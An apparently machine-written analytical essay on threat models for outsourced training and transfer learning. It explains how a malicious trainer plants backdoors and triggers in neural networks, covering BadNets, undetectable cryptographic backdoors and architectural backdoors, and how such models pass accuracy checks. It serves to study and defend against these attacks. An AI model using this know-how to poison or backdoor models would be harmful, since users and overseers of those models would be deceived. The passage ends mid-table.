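# Threat Models for Outsourced Training and Transfer Learning: The User, the Trainer and the Accuracy Threshold

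## Why models are trained by others, and the terms needed to discuss it

In outsourced training, one party needs a machine learning model and another party produces it. A bank, for instance, may hire an outside company to produce a model that reads a loan application (the customer's name, age, income and address, and the amount requested) and returns a decision to approve or refuse. The bank then tests the model on applications that it withheld from the company and for which it already knows the right answers. If the model gets enough of them right, the bank uses it.

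The example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), where the outside company is called Snoogle and may be dishonest. Snoogle could build the program so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, always produces an approval. It could then charge applicants to learn which digits to change. The bank's count would almost certainly not reveal this, because ordinary applications do not contain the change.

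The bank is the *user*, the party who needs a model and decides whether to accept the one delivered. Snoogle is the *trainer*, the party who supplies the model and may be malicious. The *delivered model* is the model the trainer hands over, whether or not the trainer is honest.

For about a decade, users have delegated training because they lack computing power and expertise, the two reasons Goldwasser and colleagues name. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stress computing power, since training a large image network often took weeks on many processors, which few individuals or firms had. As evidence of demand, they cite the rental price of one large Amazon machine, which reached its ceiling of 144 dollars an hour two days before a major conference deadline. Later work builds on their account of the exchange between user and trainer. A newer reason for delegating is lack of access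 to the model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that the owners of models such as GPT and Gemini keep the parameters confidential, so a customer who wants an adapted version has to let the owner adapt it.

### What a trainer produces

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Gu and colleagues write it as $F_\Theta:\mathbb{R}^N\to\mathbb{R}^M$, where $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. The input is a list of $N$ numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of an application, and the output is a list of $M$ numbers, one for each possible answer. In a classifier the outputs are probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the answer.

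The computation runs through layers. Each layer takes the list $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before it, multiplies it by a table of weights $w_i$, adds a list of biases $b_i$, and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$ to every entry:

$$a_i=\phi(w_i a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

The number of layers, the number of entries (neurons) in each layer and the choice of $\phi$ make up the *architecture*. The weights and biases are the parameters. A toy version of the loan classifier might turn each of the five fields into a single number, followed by one layer of ten neurons and two outputs, approve and refuse. This network has 50 weights and 10 biases for the middle layer and 20 weights and 2 biases for the outputs, or 82 parameters in all. Image networks have millions. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because it is hard to work out from such a list of numbers what the function will do on a given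 kind of input.

Training is the search for good parameters. It requires labelled examples, that is, pairs $(x_i,z_i)$ of an input and its correct answer, and a *loss function* $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the network's output on an example lies from the correct answer. A common choice takes the probability that the network assigned to the right class and returns the negative of its logarithm. A probability of 0.9 then costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 costs about 1.6. The ideal result is the set of parameters with the lowest total loss over all $S$ training examples:

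$$\Theta^*=\arg\min_{\Theta}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),z_i\big)$$

In practice nobody computes this minimum exactly. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method solves every instance, so practitioners use heuristics. The usual one, gradient descent, starts with random parameters, computes the loss on a small batch of examples, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower that loss. It then repeats this step with the next batch, often many thousands of times. Someone has to choose the size of the adjustments (the learning rate) and the size of the batches.

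The *honest model* is the one that the agreed training procedure would have produced if the trainer had followed it. Two faithful runs from different random starts usually end at different parameters, so there are strictly speaking many honest models, and a user who repeats the training and gets different parameters has not shown that the trainer cheated. In some of the attacks described by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer exploits this variation by running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampering only with the random numbers.

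### Measuring the result, and reusing it

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model is useful, since a network with enough parameters can memorise them. The standard remedy is to keep some labelled examples out of training as a *validation set*. The model's validation accuracy is the share of these that it classifies correctly. If the bank holds back 1,000 applications and the delivered model gets 940 right, the accuracy is 94 per cent. In the exchange that Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts the delivered model only if its validation accuracy reaches a target, the *acceptance threshold* $a^*$. She may base the threshold on her knowledge of the field, the score of a simpler model that she trained herself, or her contract with the trainer.

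A user can also avoid most of the computation of training by starting from an existing model. *Transfer learning* means adapting a model trained for one task to another by retraining some or all of its parameters. Making small adjustments to existing parameters, instead of starting them afresh, is commonly called fine-tuning. Transfer learning works because part of what a network learns is general. The early layers of an image network often respond to edges and simple shapes, which are as useful for Swedish traffic signs as for American ones, so the user may keep those layers and retrain only the last few. Gu and colleagues also cite a model that classifies the sentiment of book reviews and can be adapted to DVD reviews. They estimate that a few hours of transfer learning on a single graphics processor could often match the best available results, while training from scratch would take weeks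 on many processors.

The saving has a price in trust. Whoever trained the original model shaped the parameters that the user keeps.

### Backdoors and triggers

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, put in by the trainer, that appears only on inputs with a property the trainer chose, called the *trigger*. In one experiment in *BadNets*, a network was trained to recognise American street signs, and one trigger was a yellow Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues were concerned that a car could mistake a stop sign with such a note for a speed limit sign and drive through the intersection. On signs without the note, the network lost less than 1 per cent in accuracy. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger is called *clean accuracy*, and it is practically all that an ordinary validation set can measure, because the user does not know the trigger and has no reason to include it.

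A trigger can be too subtle for a person to notice. In the loan example, it is a pattern in digits that a loan officer would overlook. Goldwasser and colleagues let the trigger differ between applications, so that anyone with a secret key can compute the small change to any application that flips the decision. They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient test in a stated class can distinguish the delivered model from an honest one.

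Backdoors resemble a better-known weakness, the adversarial example, which is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial examples occur even in honestly trained networks, and an attacker has to find them, whereas the trainer chooses a backdoor's trigger and its effect in advance. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with particular properties differently.

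### Buying computing power, buying expertise, downloading a model

"Outsourcing" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in how much the user decides. She may know exactly what training she wants and lack only the computers to run it. She may have data and a goal and leave the method to the trainer. Or she may take a finished model from a public repository.

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, is a current example of buying computing power. According to its documentation, *Tinker*, the user writes the training loop herself, including the data and the loss function, on a machine that needs no graphics processor. The company's hardware then carries out “the exact computation you specified”. The service adapts models of between one billion and more than a trillion parameters by low-rank adaptation, which trains a comparatively small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones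 unchanged. The user can download the result. She has complete control over the instructions but, at least as the service describes itself, she takes the company's word that its machines followed them.

OpenAI's training services are closer to the purchase of expertise. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that the customer submits training data and OpenAI applies an algorithm it implemented itself. Jin and colleagues report that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI and can use them only by sending queries to its servers. The customer therefore never holds the model and cannot read its parameters. The services don't fit the category perfectly, because she still supplies her own data. A bank that handed over a business problem and asked for whatever model solved it best would be a purer case.

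What the user can later check depends on how much of the training procedure she specified. If she specified all of it, she can compare the trainer's work with a definite computation. If she left the procedure to the trainer, there may be no agreed procedure to compare the work with, which makes it less clear what counts as an honest model. Goldwasser and colleagues say that proofs that a trainer ran the right computation deal only with buying computing power, and that buying expertise is considerably harder to handle.

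Downloading is the arrangement with the best public figures. Hugging Face is the largest repository of open models, and its catalogue page, *Models*, listed 3,192,960 of them in late October 2026. This count reflects supply more than use. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese press account of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, states that 85.6 per cent of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5 per cent of the repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Most users therefore depend on a small number of trainers.

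Many of them then build on the models they downloaded. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen family of models had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's count is lower, at more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Neither figure measures transfer learning exactly, since some derivatives probably only compress a model or convert it to another file format. Even so, the practice has clearly grown beyond what Gu and colleagues saw in 2017, when users mostly applied transfer learning to image recognition and the available pre-trained models were networks such as AlexNet and VGG.

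### What a threat model states

Whether any of these users is safe depends on what the trainer can do and what the user can see. Security researchers write down their assumptions about both in a *threat model*, which specifies the parties, what each of them knows and can do, what the attacker wants, and what counts as success.

Jin and colleagues give an example of a threat model for fine-tuning in the cloud, where the parties are a client and a cloud provider. The client chooses the data and the training settings but never sees the model's parameters. The provider runs all the machinery, knows exactly how the client's auditing scheme works, and wants to manipulate the training or the later use of the model without getting caught. The only component outside its control is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that protects its code and data even from the operating system.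 The client succeeds if she can confirm that training used the agreed data, model and settings, and that the answers she receives come from the resulting model. Attacks on the protected hardware are out of scope, so if one succeeded, the guarantee would no longer hold, but the proposal would not have failed on its own terms.

The definition of a successful attack varies as much as the list of powers. For Gu and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the delivered model passes the user's accuracy check and misbehaves on the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also require the delivered model to be indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, either to a user who can only query it or, in the stronger version, to a user who can read every parameter. Results about one kind of success do not automatically carry over to the other, and papers that use the word "backdoor" for both can easily mislead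 readers.

### What changed in 2017

Attacks on model training are older than *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues trace them to spam filters, where an attacker could feed in messages that led the filter to block legitimate mail, and to systems for detecting viruses and network intrusions, which attackers could teach to raise false alarms. In these attacks, called *poisoning*, the attacker adds his own examples to the training data. This earlier work typically assumed that he controlled a fixed proportion of the data, or that the system kept learning from new inputs, some of which were his. It also assumed that he could not change the training algorithm. That was sensible when models were inexpensive enough for owners to train their own.

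It also left the owner with a fairly good defence. Gu and colleagues consider an earlier study by Shen and colleagues the closest to their own. In that study, many participants contribute data to a shared model, and an attacker who poisons 10 per cent of the data can make the model misclassify a chosen class 99 per cent of the time. But the model then fails on ordinary members of that class, so a validation set would probably expose the damage before anyone used the model.

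*BadNets* dropped the assumption that a model's owner trains it. If the user outsources training, the attacker is the trainer, and he can add or relabel examples, change the learning rate, or write the parameters by hand. His only constraints are that the parameters he returns must fit the architecture the user specified and that the model must be as accurate as she expects.

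## The outsourced training model: what each party knows, does and wants

Gu and colleagues describe outsourced training as an exchange in three steps. The user has a training set $D_{train}$ and wants parameters for a network $F_\Theta$. She sends the trainer a description of $F$, that is, its architecture. The trainer returns a list of parameters, $\Theta'$. She then runs the delivered model $F_{\Theta'}$ on her validation set $D_{valid}$, which contains $V$ labelled examples $(x_i,z_i)$, and computes its accuracy:

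$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'},D_{valid})=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max F_{\Theta'}(x_i)=z_i\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the class with the highest probability is the right one, and 0 otherwise. The user accepts the model if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'},D_{valid})\ge a^*$$

The user accepts the model if its accuracy on her held-out data is at least $a^*$, and considers nothing else. She does not examine the parameters or ask for evidence of how the trainer found them. If the bank sets $a^*$ at 92 per cent and holds back 1,000 loan applications, it accepts any model that gets at least 920 of them right and rejects the rest.

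Gu and colleagues do not state outright that the user hands over her training set, though the cloud services they have in mind work that way. In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), she sends the data along with the description of the network. Gu and colleagues' definition also leaves open whether the trainer knows $a^*$. He does if a contract fixes the threshold. If the user took it from a small model she trained herself, he has to guess, and his safest course is to deliver the most accurate model he can.

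### What the attacker wants

Write $\Theta^*$ for the parameters of the honest model and $\Theta^{adv}$ for those that a malicious trainer returns. He has two goals. His model must pass the check:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}},D_{valid})\ge a^*$$

It must also misbehave when the trigger is present. To express this, Gu and colleagues use a function $\mathcal{P}:\mathbb{R}^N\to\{0,1\}$, which equals 1 on inputs that carry the trigger and 0 on all others, and a function $l$, which gives the class that the backdoored model outputs on such an input. Whenever an input $x$ carries the trigger, two conditions must hold:

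$$l(x)=\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad l(x)\neq\arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

On every triggered input, the delivered model outputs $l(x)$, which differs from what an honestly trained model would have output. In a targeted attack, the trainer chooses $l(x)$ in advance, for instance by swapping two labels. In an untargeted attack, $l(x)$ can be any wrong answer.

Gu and colleagues write that the backdoor should not reduce accuracy on the validation set, but their formula for passing the check is weaker and only requires accuracy to stay at or above $a^*$. If an honestly trained model would score 95 per cent and the bank's threshold is 92, the backdoored model can score up to three points lower and still pass.

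The inequality sign in the other formula also restricts what $\mathcal{P}$ can be. Suppose the attacker wants every road sign with a yellow note on it to be classified as a speed limit. The honest model already gives that answer for a speed-limit sign with a note, so the condition fails. $\mathcal{P}$ therefore has to mean "a stop sign with a note on it" rather than just "a note". The trigger in this definition is a property of the whole input, including what the input depicts.

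### What limits the trainer

The trainer can freely change the training data, the settings and the final parameters, but cannot change the architecture or see the validation set.

If the trainer could change the architecture, a backdoor would be trivial to build. Gu and colleagues sketch a design in which one network performs the intended task, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network's output whenever the trigger is present. They rule this design out because the user specified the architecture, and in the 2019 journal version they add that she would easily detect a change to it. The backdoor therefore has to fit into the parameters of a network that she sized for the intended task alone. The 2017 experiments were designed to test whether such a network has enough capacity for both.

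Keeping the validation set secret stops the trainer from memorising the examples on which the user will judge him, but he can still estimate his score before delivering the model. Liu and colleagues assume that the validation set comes from the same distribution as the training data, so he can hold back some of the training data and test on that. He can also train many models and choose among them. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) did this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. For each kind of attack, they trained 50 models, discarded those with less than 75 per cent accuracy on test data, and kept the one on which the trigger had the strongest effect.

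### The experiments on digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their baseline, an honestly trained standard network with four layers, classified 99.5 per cent of the test images correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

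In the single-target attacks, the backdoored network was meant to read one digit as another whenever the bright pixel was present. The researchers tried all 90 pairs of digits. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the baseline's (17 images in 10,000), and for some pairs it was 0.05 points below. On triggered images, they measured error against the attacker's labels, so a low figure means a successful attack. The highest error rate was 0.09 per cent, for the network meant to read 1 as 5.

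A more demanding attack made the network label each triggered digit as the next one up. The network had to learn two complete ways of labelling the digits and switch between them. On clean images, its average error was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for the baseline. On triggered images, it was 0.56 per cent. The ordinary four-layer network had enough capacity for both tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that networks vulnerable to backdoors have spare learning capacity.

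The journal version reports a clean error of 0.45 to 0.67 per cent for the single-target attacks, against a baseline of 0.5 per cent, which agrees with the earlier figures. Its conclusion is stronger, though. In 2017 the researchers wrote that validation testing alone was not sufficient to detect the attack, and in 2019 they wrote that validation testing could not detect it. The difference hardly matters for MNIST, but it matters a good deal for their other experiment.

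### The experiments on traffic signs

The second task was closer to real use. The network had to find road signs in images from a car-mounted camera and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The data set contained 8,612 images of American roads. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign.

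For each trigger, Gu and colleagues built a network meant to misread stop signs with that trigger as speed limits. They also report a random-target network, meant to misclassify any sign with a yellow square, regardless of which wrong answer it gave. The table shows accuracy on clean signs, in per cent, and the effect of the trigger.

| Network | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average | Effect of the trigger |
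|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | none intended |
| Yellow square | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.3% of stop signs read as speed limits |
| Bomb | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 94.2% of stop signs read as speed limits |
| Flower | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.7% of stop signs read as speed limits |
| Yellow square, random target | 87.8 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 1.3% of signs read correctly |

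The researchers had added the triggers to the signs in these images digitally. To test whether the attack also worked with a physical trigger, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This single photograph shows that the attack can work outside the data set, but not how often it would.

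The journal version repeats all the traffic-sign figures. The four-page workshop version of 2017 gives only the averages for the yellow square, 89.3 per cent against the baseline's 90. In both longer versions, the baseline's accuracy on stop signs is 89.7 per cent in one table and 87.8 in another. The higher figure is probably right, because the lower one does not produce the published average of 90.0. The lower figure also matches the backdoored network's score, which suggests a copying error.

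Whether the user would have accepted these models depends on the threshold $a^*$, for which Gu and colleagues never give a value. They call the three single-target networks comparable to the baseline and conclude that they would pass validation. At a threshold of 90.0 per cent, the baseline just passes, the flower network also passes, and the other three fail. At 89 per cent the yellow square network passes too, at 87 the bomb network does, and at 86 all four do. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the random-target attack and got 85 per cent on clean signs, so their version would fail even at 86.

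The claim that validation testing cannot detect the attack is too strong for traffic signs. A strict user would have rejected three of the four backdoored models, although she would have learned only that they were not accurate enough. She would have accepted the fourth, the flower network, which misclassified nearly 94 per cent of triggered stop signs and scored higher than the honest baseline. A later section covers how she should choose $a^*$ and how far a score can move by chance.

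### What the average leaves out

A user who looked only at average accuracy would also have missed that the bomb network's accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, because the average fell by only 2.9 points. The published averages fit a test set of roughly 30 per cent stop signs, 23 per cent speed-limit signs and 47 per cent warning signs, so a 12-point drop on speed-limit signs lowers the average by less than 3 points.

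The flower network is a better illustration because it passes when the accuracy threshold is 90 per cent. It lost 3.6 points on speed-limit signs but gained 2.1 on warning signs, which are about twice as common, so its average rose slightly.

All four backdoored networks did worse than the baseline on clean speed-limit signs. If the user had required 85 per cent accuracy on each class separately, she would have accepted the baseline and rejected all four. I derived this rule from the same figures, though, so I would not put much weight on it.

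Chance may also account for part of the pattern. Each row of the table describes a single trained network, and accuracy varies even among networks trained without a backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, trained a network on German traffic signs five times without a backdoor and got an average accuracy of 92.52 per cent, give or take 0.59. Accuracy on a single class will usually vary more, since it is measured on fewer signs. Still, a drop of 12 points is large. Liu and colleagues set aside 1,724 images of the American data for testing. A test set of that size, with one sign per image, would contain about 400 speed-limit signs, and 12 points would be about 48 of them.

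### Three weak points in the definition

The definition compares the delivered model with one honest model, $\Theta^*$, which Gu and colleagues introduce as the exact minimum of the training loss. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a benign trainer may return something else. Honest runs also differ in accuracy. Jia and colleagues trained five honest models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and their accuracy averaged 91.77 per cent, give or take 0.17. Two networks that scored 91.6 and 91.9 per cent on the same photographs would disagree on at least 0.3 per cent of them, and on 16.5 per cent if they never misclassified the same photograph.

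Under these formulas, an honest model can count as backdoored. If two honest models both pass the threshold, we can call one of them $\Theta^*$ and set $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$ on exactly those inputs where they disagree. The other model then meets both of the attacker's conditions. Only the text around the formulas excludes this case, because it specifies that the attacker *chose* the property $\mathcal{P}$. The user cannot tell from the parameters whether the trainer did so. She also cannot compare the model with $\Theta^*$, because she never sees it, and if she could train an honest model herself, she would not need the trainer. Later definitions avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions of models, as a later section explains.

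*TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) uses a simpler definition of a backdoor that does not involve $\Theta^*$. The trigger is a function $T$ that turns an ordinary image $x$ into a triggered image $T(x)$. A backdoor must change the model's answer from one of a set of source classes to a target class $c_t$ when the attacker applies $T$. This definition compares the delivered model's answers on the same image with and without the trigger.

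They also add three conditions that $\mathcal{P}$ lacks. A triggered image should be unlikely to occur naturally, it should differ little from the original, and the trigger should rarely change the true class. The last condition keeps correct answers from being counted as attacks. If someone covered a stop sign with a real speed-limit sign, for example, a model that answered "speed limit" would be right.

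The next weakness is that Gu and colleagues require a changed answer on every triggered input. In their own experiments, between 5.8 and 9.7 per cent of the triggered stop signs were not classified as speed limits, so, taken literally, the definition means that none of those networks has the intended backdoor. Letting $\mathcal{P}$ cover only the inputs on which the attack worked would solve this problem, but then almost any attack, however weak, would meet the definition.

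Experimenters report a success rate instead. For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues use the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. For untargeted attacks they use

$$1-\frac{A_{backdoor}}{A_{clean}}$$

where $A_{backdoor}$ and $A_{clean}$ are the model's accuracy on triggered and on clean inputs. The random-target network in the table above scores $1-1.3/86.4$, or about 98.5 per cent.

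Researchers do not agree on how high the rate must be. Liu and colleagues include a speech-recognition attack that worked on 77 per cent of triggered recordings. Huster and Ekwedike required at least 60 per cent in one set of experiments. Jia and colleagues want to detect any attack that does better than random guessing, which is 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. A defence that "detects backdoors" may therefore face a much harder or easier task in one paper than in another.

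The untargeted formula also doesn't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the sticker, which covers part of the sign and makes it harder for even an honest network to read. With the yellow square on the signs, the honest baseline's accuracy fell from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent, so the formula gives it a success rate of nearly 9 per cent although it has no backdoor. The original definition by Gu and colleagues separates the two effects by comparing the two models on the same triggered input.

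The third weakness is that the definition treats acceptance as certain. Whether a model reaches $a^*$ is fixed for a given validation set, but the trainer does not know that set, and the same model would score a little differently on another thousand loan applications. He can therefore only make acceptance likely. An honest trainer runs the same risk of rejection.

These repairs fit together. Let $q$ be the chance of acceptance that the attacker is content with, and $s$ the success rate he wants. His goals are then

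$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}},D_{valid})\ge a^*\big]\ge q\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr\big[\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(T(x))=c_t\big]\ge s$$

The probability on the left is over the validation sets the user might have drawn, and the one on the right is over ordinary inputs $x$ from the source classes. An experimenter who knows $T$ can estimate both, and can run several honest models on the same triggered inputs to measure how often they output $c_t$ anyway. The user cannot estimate the probability on the right because she does not know $T$.

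### How later papers changed the exchange

Later papers kept the two parties but divided the decisions between them differently. The table compares five versions. Its entry for Bober-Irizar and colleagues covers the case in which the user runs the delivered model without retraining it.

| Version | Data | Architecture | Training procedure | Randomness | Who sees the parameters | What the user checks |
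|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2017 | User's, but the trainer can alter them | User | Trainer | Trainer | Both | Validation accuracy against $a^*$ |
| Liu and colleagues, 2018 | User's, but the trainer can alter them | User | Trainer | Trainer | Both | Validation accuracy, for instance against a contractual threshold; she then tries to disable any backdoor |
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2022 | Trainer | Trainer | Trainer | Trainer | Both | Performance on her own data |
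| Jia and colleagues, 2025 | User | User | User | User picks the starting parameters, servers the rest | Both, at intervals during training | Whether several servers return similar models |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | User | Provider, who owns the base model | User chooses the settings, provider runs the training | Left open | Provider only | Samples of the recorded training |

The entries for 2025 and 2026 show what the user and provider agree on. A dishonest provider may still depart from the agreement, and the user's check is meant to detect this. In the 2017, 2018 and 2022 versions, the two parties agree on almost no procedure. None of the three assigns control of the random numbers to anyone, so the trainer has it by default and can carry out the attacks by Goldwasser and colleagues that tamper only with randomness.

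Liu and colleagues assume such a powerful trainer because they are proposing a defence, and a defence that stops only weak attackers gives the user little reason for confidence. Some earlier papers assumed an attacker who had no access to the training data or did not know the architecture. Those assumptions suit a paper about attacks, where the aim is to show that even a weak attacker can do damage.

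Bober-Irizar and colleagues give the trainer the most freedom, since he also supplies the architecture. They doubt that a user would notice a tampered design, because automated searches now produce architectures that people find hard to inspect, and programmers often copy network definitions from someone else's code. Yet the extra freedom gives the attacker almost no advantage when the user runs the model as delivered. On CIFAR-10, the trigger cut the accuracy of a network with a *BadNets* backdoor from 81.2 to 10.1 per cent, and that of a network with a backdoor in its architecture from 80.2 to 10.0 per cent. Both results are about the level of guessing. Keeping control of the architecture therefore does little to protect a user who only measures accuracy. It matters more when she retrains the model, because a backdoor in the architecture can survive even if she discards all the parameters.

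Jia and colleagues let the user make nearly every decision and give her access to several cloud companies. She chooses the data, the architecture, the algorithm, the settings and the starting parameters, and she downloads the model at intervals. But she has to assume that some of the companies are honest and that the dishonest ones do not collude.

In the version by Jin and colleagues, the user again has no access to the parameters. She can still measure accuracy by querying the model, but she has no guarantee that later queries are answered by the same model she tested. Her evidence has to come from records of the training, and a later section examines how well audits of those records work.

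The last two versions also widen what counts as cheating. Under the 2017 definition, a trainer who skips half the agreed training steps to save money is not cheating as long as his model reaches $a^*$. Jin and colleagues treat skipping steps or substituting a cheaper model as an attack in itself, because the client does not get the computation they paid for.

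## The transfer learning model: adapting a downloaded model to a new task

A user who downloads a model and adapts it to her own task changes its parameters after the trainer has published them, which should reduce the trainer's control over the final model. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues therefore define this case separately from outsourced training.

### The second definition

The trainer publishes a model $F_{\Theta^{adv}}$ in an online repository, and the user downloads it. She may first measure its accuracy on its original task, using either the public validation set that usually accompanies such a model or private examples if she has any. She then retrains some or all of it on her own data. The adapted model is

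$$F^{tl}_{\Theta^{adv,tl}}:\mathbb{R}^N\to\mathbb{R}^{M'}$$

where $tl$ stands for transfer learning. It takes the same kind of input, a list of $N$ numbers, but chooses among $M'$ answers instead of $M$. Finally, she measures its accuracy on a validation set for the new task.

To say what counts as a successful attack, Gu and colleagues compare this model with one that the user never builds, namely the model she would have got by adapting an honest version of the download. They write it as $F^{tl}_{\Theta^{*,tl}}$. The attacker has two goals. The adapted model must have high accuracy on the user's validation set for the new task, and on every input from that task that carries the trigger it must differ from the adapted honest model:

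$$\mathcal{P}(x)=1\ \Rightarrow\ F^{tl}_{\Theta^{adv,tl}}(x)\neq F^{tl}_{\Theta^{*,tl}}(x)$$

In the 2019 journal version, Gu and colleagues add a third goal. The published model must also be accurate on its original task, or it would fail a check before adaptation.

Taken literally, the formula compares two full lists of probabilities, which will differ at least slightly between any two separately trained networks. Gu and colleagues presumably mean the class with the highest probability, as in their first definition. The second definition also omits the first's function $l(x)$, which gives the answer the attacker wants. This makes sense because a trainer who doesn't know which classes the user will add can't pick one of them in advance, so he has to settle for any wrong answer.

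The journal version treats outsourced training as a special case of transfer learning, where the new task is the same as the old one and the user retrains nothing. This holds for the formulas, but it leaves out some differences in who decides what.

### What the trainer gains and loses

A trainer who publishes a model chooses its architecture, which the user would specify if she ordered the model. Gu and colleagues used a standard network in their transfer experiment, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues exploited this choice. Their attacker published a network for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. A *BadNets* backdoor faded gradually during fine-tuning. A backdoor made by directly editing the parameters disappeared after a single pass through the user's data, but one built into the architecture remained.

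In a harsher test, the user discarded every parameter and trained the same architecture from scratch on photographs of faces. This removed the two backdoors in the parameters. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of guessing. A user can avoid the architectural backdoor by loading the downloaded parameters into her own copy of the architecture, if the publisher used a standard one.

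The trainer does not know the new task, has none of its data, and cannot change the model once the user starts retraining. He can test the model before he publishes it, but only on adaptations he imagines a user might make.

### Why the threshold is harder to set

The usual sources for the acceptance threshold $a^*$ help less with a downloaded model. A contract is rare, because someone who publishes a model for free is unlikely to promise anything about a task he doesn't know about. A simple model that the user trains herself will give a low threshold, since people tend to download models when they have too little data or computing power to train a good one. Knowledge of the field may help, but less if the task is new.

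The user ideally wants to know the accuracy of $F^{tl}_{\Theta^{*,tl}}$, the adapted honest model. To measure it, she would need an honest version of the download, and if she had one she would use it instead. As a partial substitute, she can adapt several models from unrelated publishers and use the best accuracy as a benchmark. This multiplies the computation, though transfer learning requires little enough that she may not mind. A gap between two models would still be weak evidence of tampering, because honest models with different designs also differ in accuracy.

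Before adapting the model, the user can't rely on the accuracy figure that the publisher normally provides, because he reports it himself. Testing the model on the public validation set isn't a reliable check either, since he could have trained on that set. A user who orders a model keeps her validation set secret to prevent this. With a downloaded model, she needs private examples of the original task to get the same protection, and someone who wants to read Swedish road signs may have no private collection of American ones.

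### From American to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested the definition on that pair of tasks. They took a backdoored network that sorted American signs into three classes and, acting as an unsuspecting user, adapted it to Swedish signs in five classes. They kept the early layers and retrained the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they did the same with an honestly trained American network. The table shows accuracy on Swedish signs, in per cent.

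| Class of sign | Clean, honest | Clean, backdoored | Triggered, honest | Triggered, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 62.4 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 40.9 |
| Other | 59.3 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 44.2 |
| Average | 72.7 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 61.6 |

On clean signs, the backdoored network was 2.2 points more accurate than the honestly trained one, so no threshold on average accuracy could have rejected only the backdoored network. With the trigger present, accuracy fell by 13.3 points for the backdoored network and 2.5 points for the honestly trained one, which showed that the backdoor had survived the adaptation. The researchers found that it survived because neurons in the last layer the user kept, which had responded only to the trigger in the American network, did the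 same in the Swedish one.

The backdoor had also become much weaker in the Swedish network. Gu and colleagues seem to have started from a random-target network, since their plots of the American network's neurons come from one. The random-target network they give figures for had a success rate of about 98.5 per cent on American signs. The same formula gives a rate of about 18 per cent for the Swedish network.

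Some of the remaining loss is due to the sticker itself. On warning signs, the honest network's accuracy fell by 17.3 points when the trigger was present, from 68.1 to 50.8 per cent, while the backdoored network's fell by 22.6 points. Gu and colleagues write that the honest network shows no similar drop, which is true of the average but not of this class.

A private check before adaptation might have been more useful than the one after it. The same random-target network scored 86.4 per cent on clean American signs, against 90.0 for the honestly trained one. If the user downloaded this network, a threshold of 90 per cent on the original task would have led her to reject it before adapting it.

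The researchers then made stronger versions of the backdoored American network and adapted each in the same way. The number $k$ gives each version's strength, and $k=1$ is the network in the table above.

| Strength $k$ | Clean accuracy | Difference from honest (72.7) | Triggered accuracy | Difference from honest (70.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | +2.2 | 61.6 | −8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | −1.4 | 49.7 | −20.5 |
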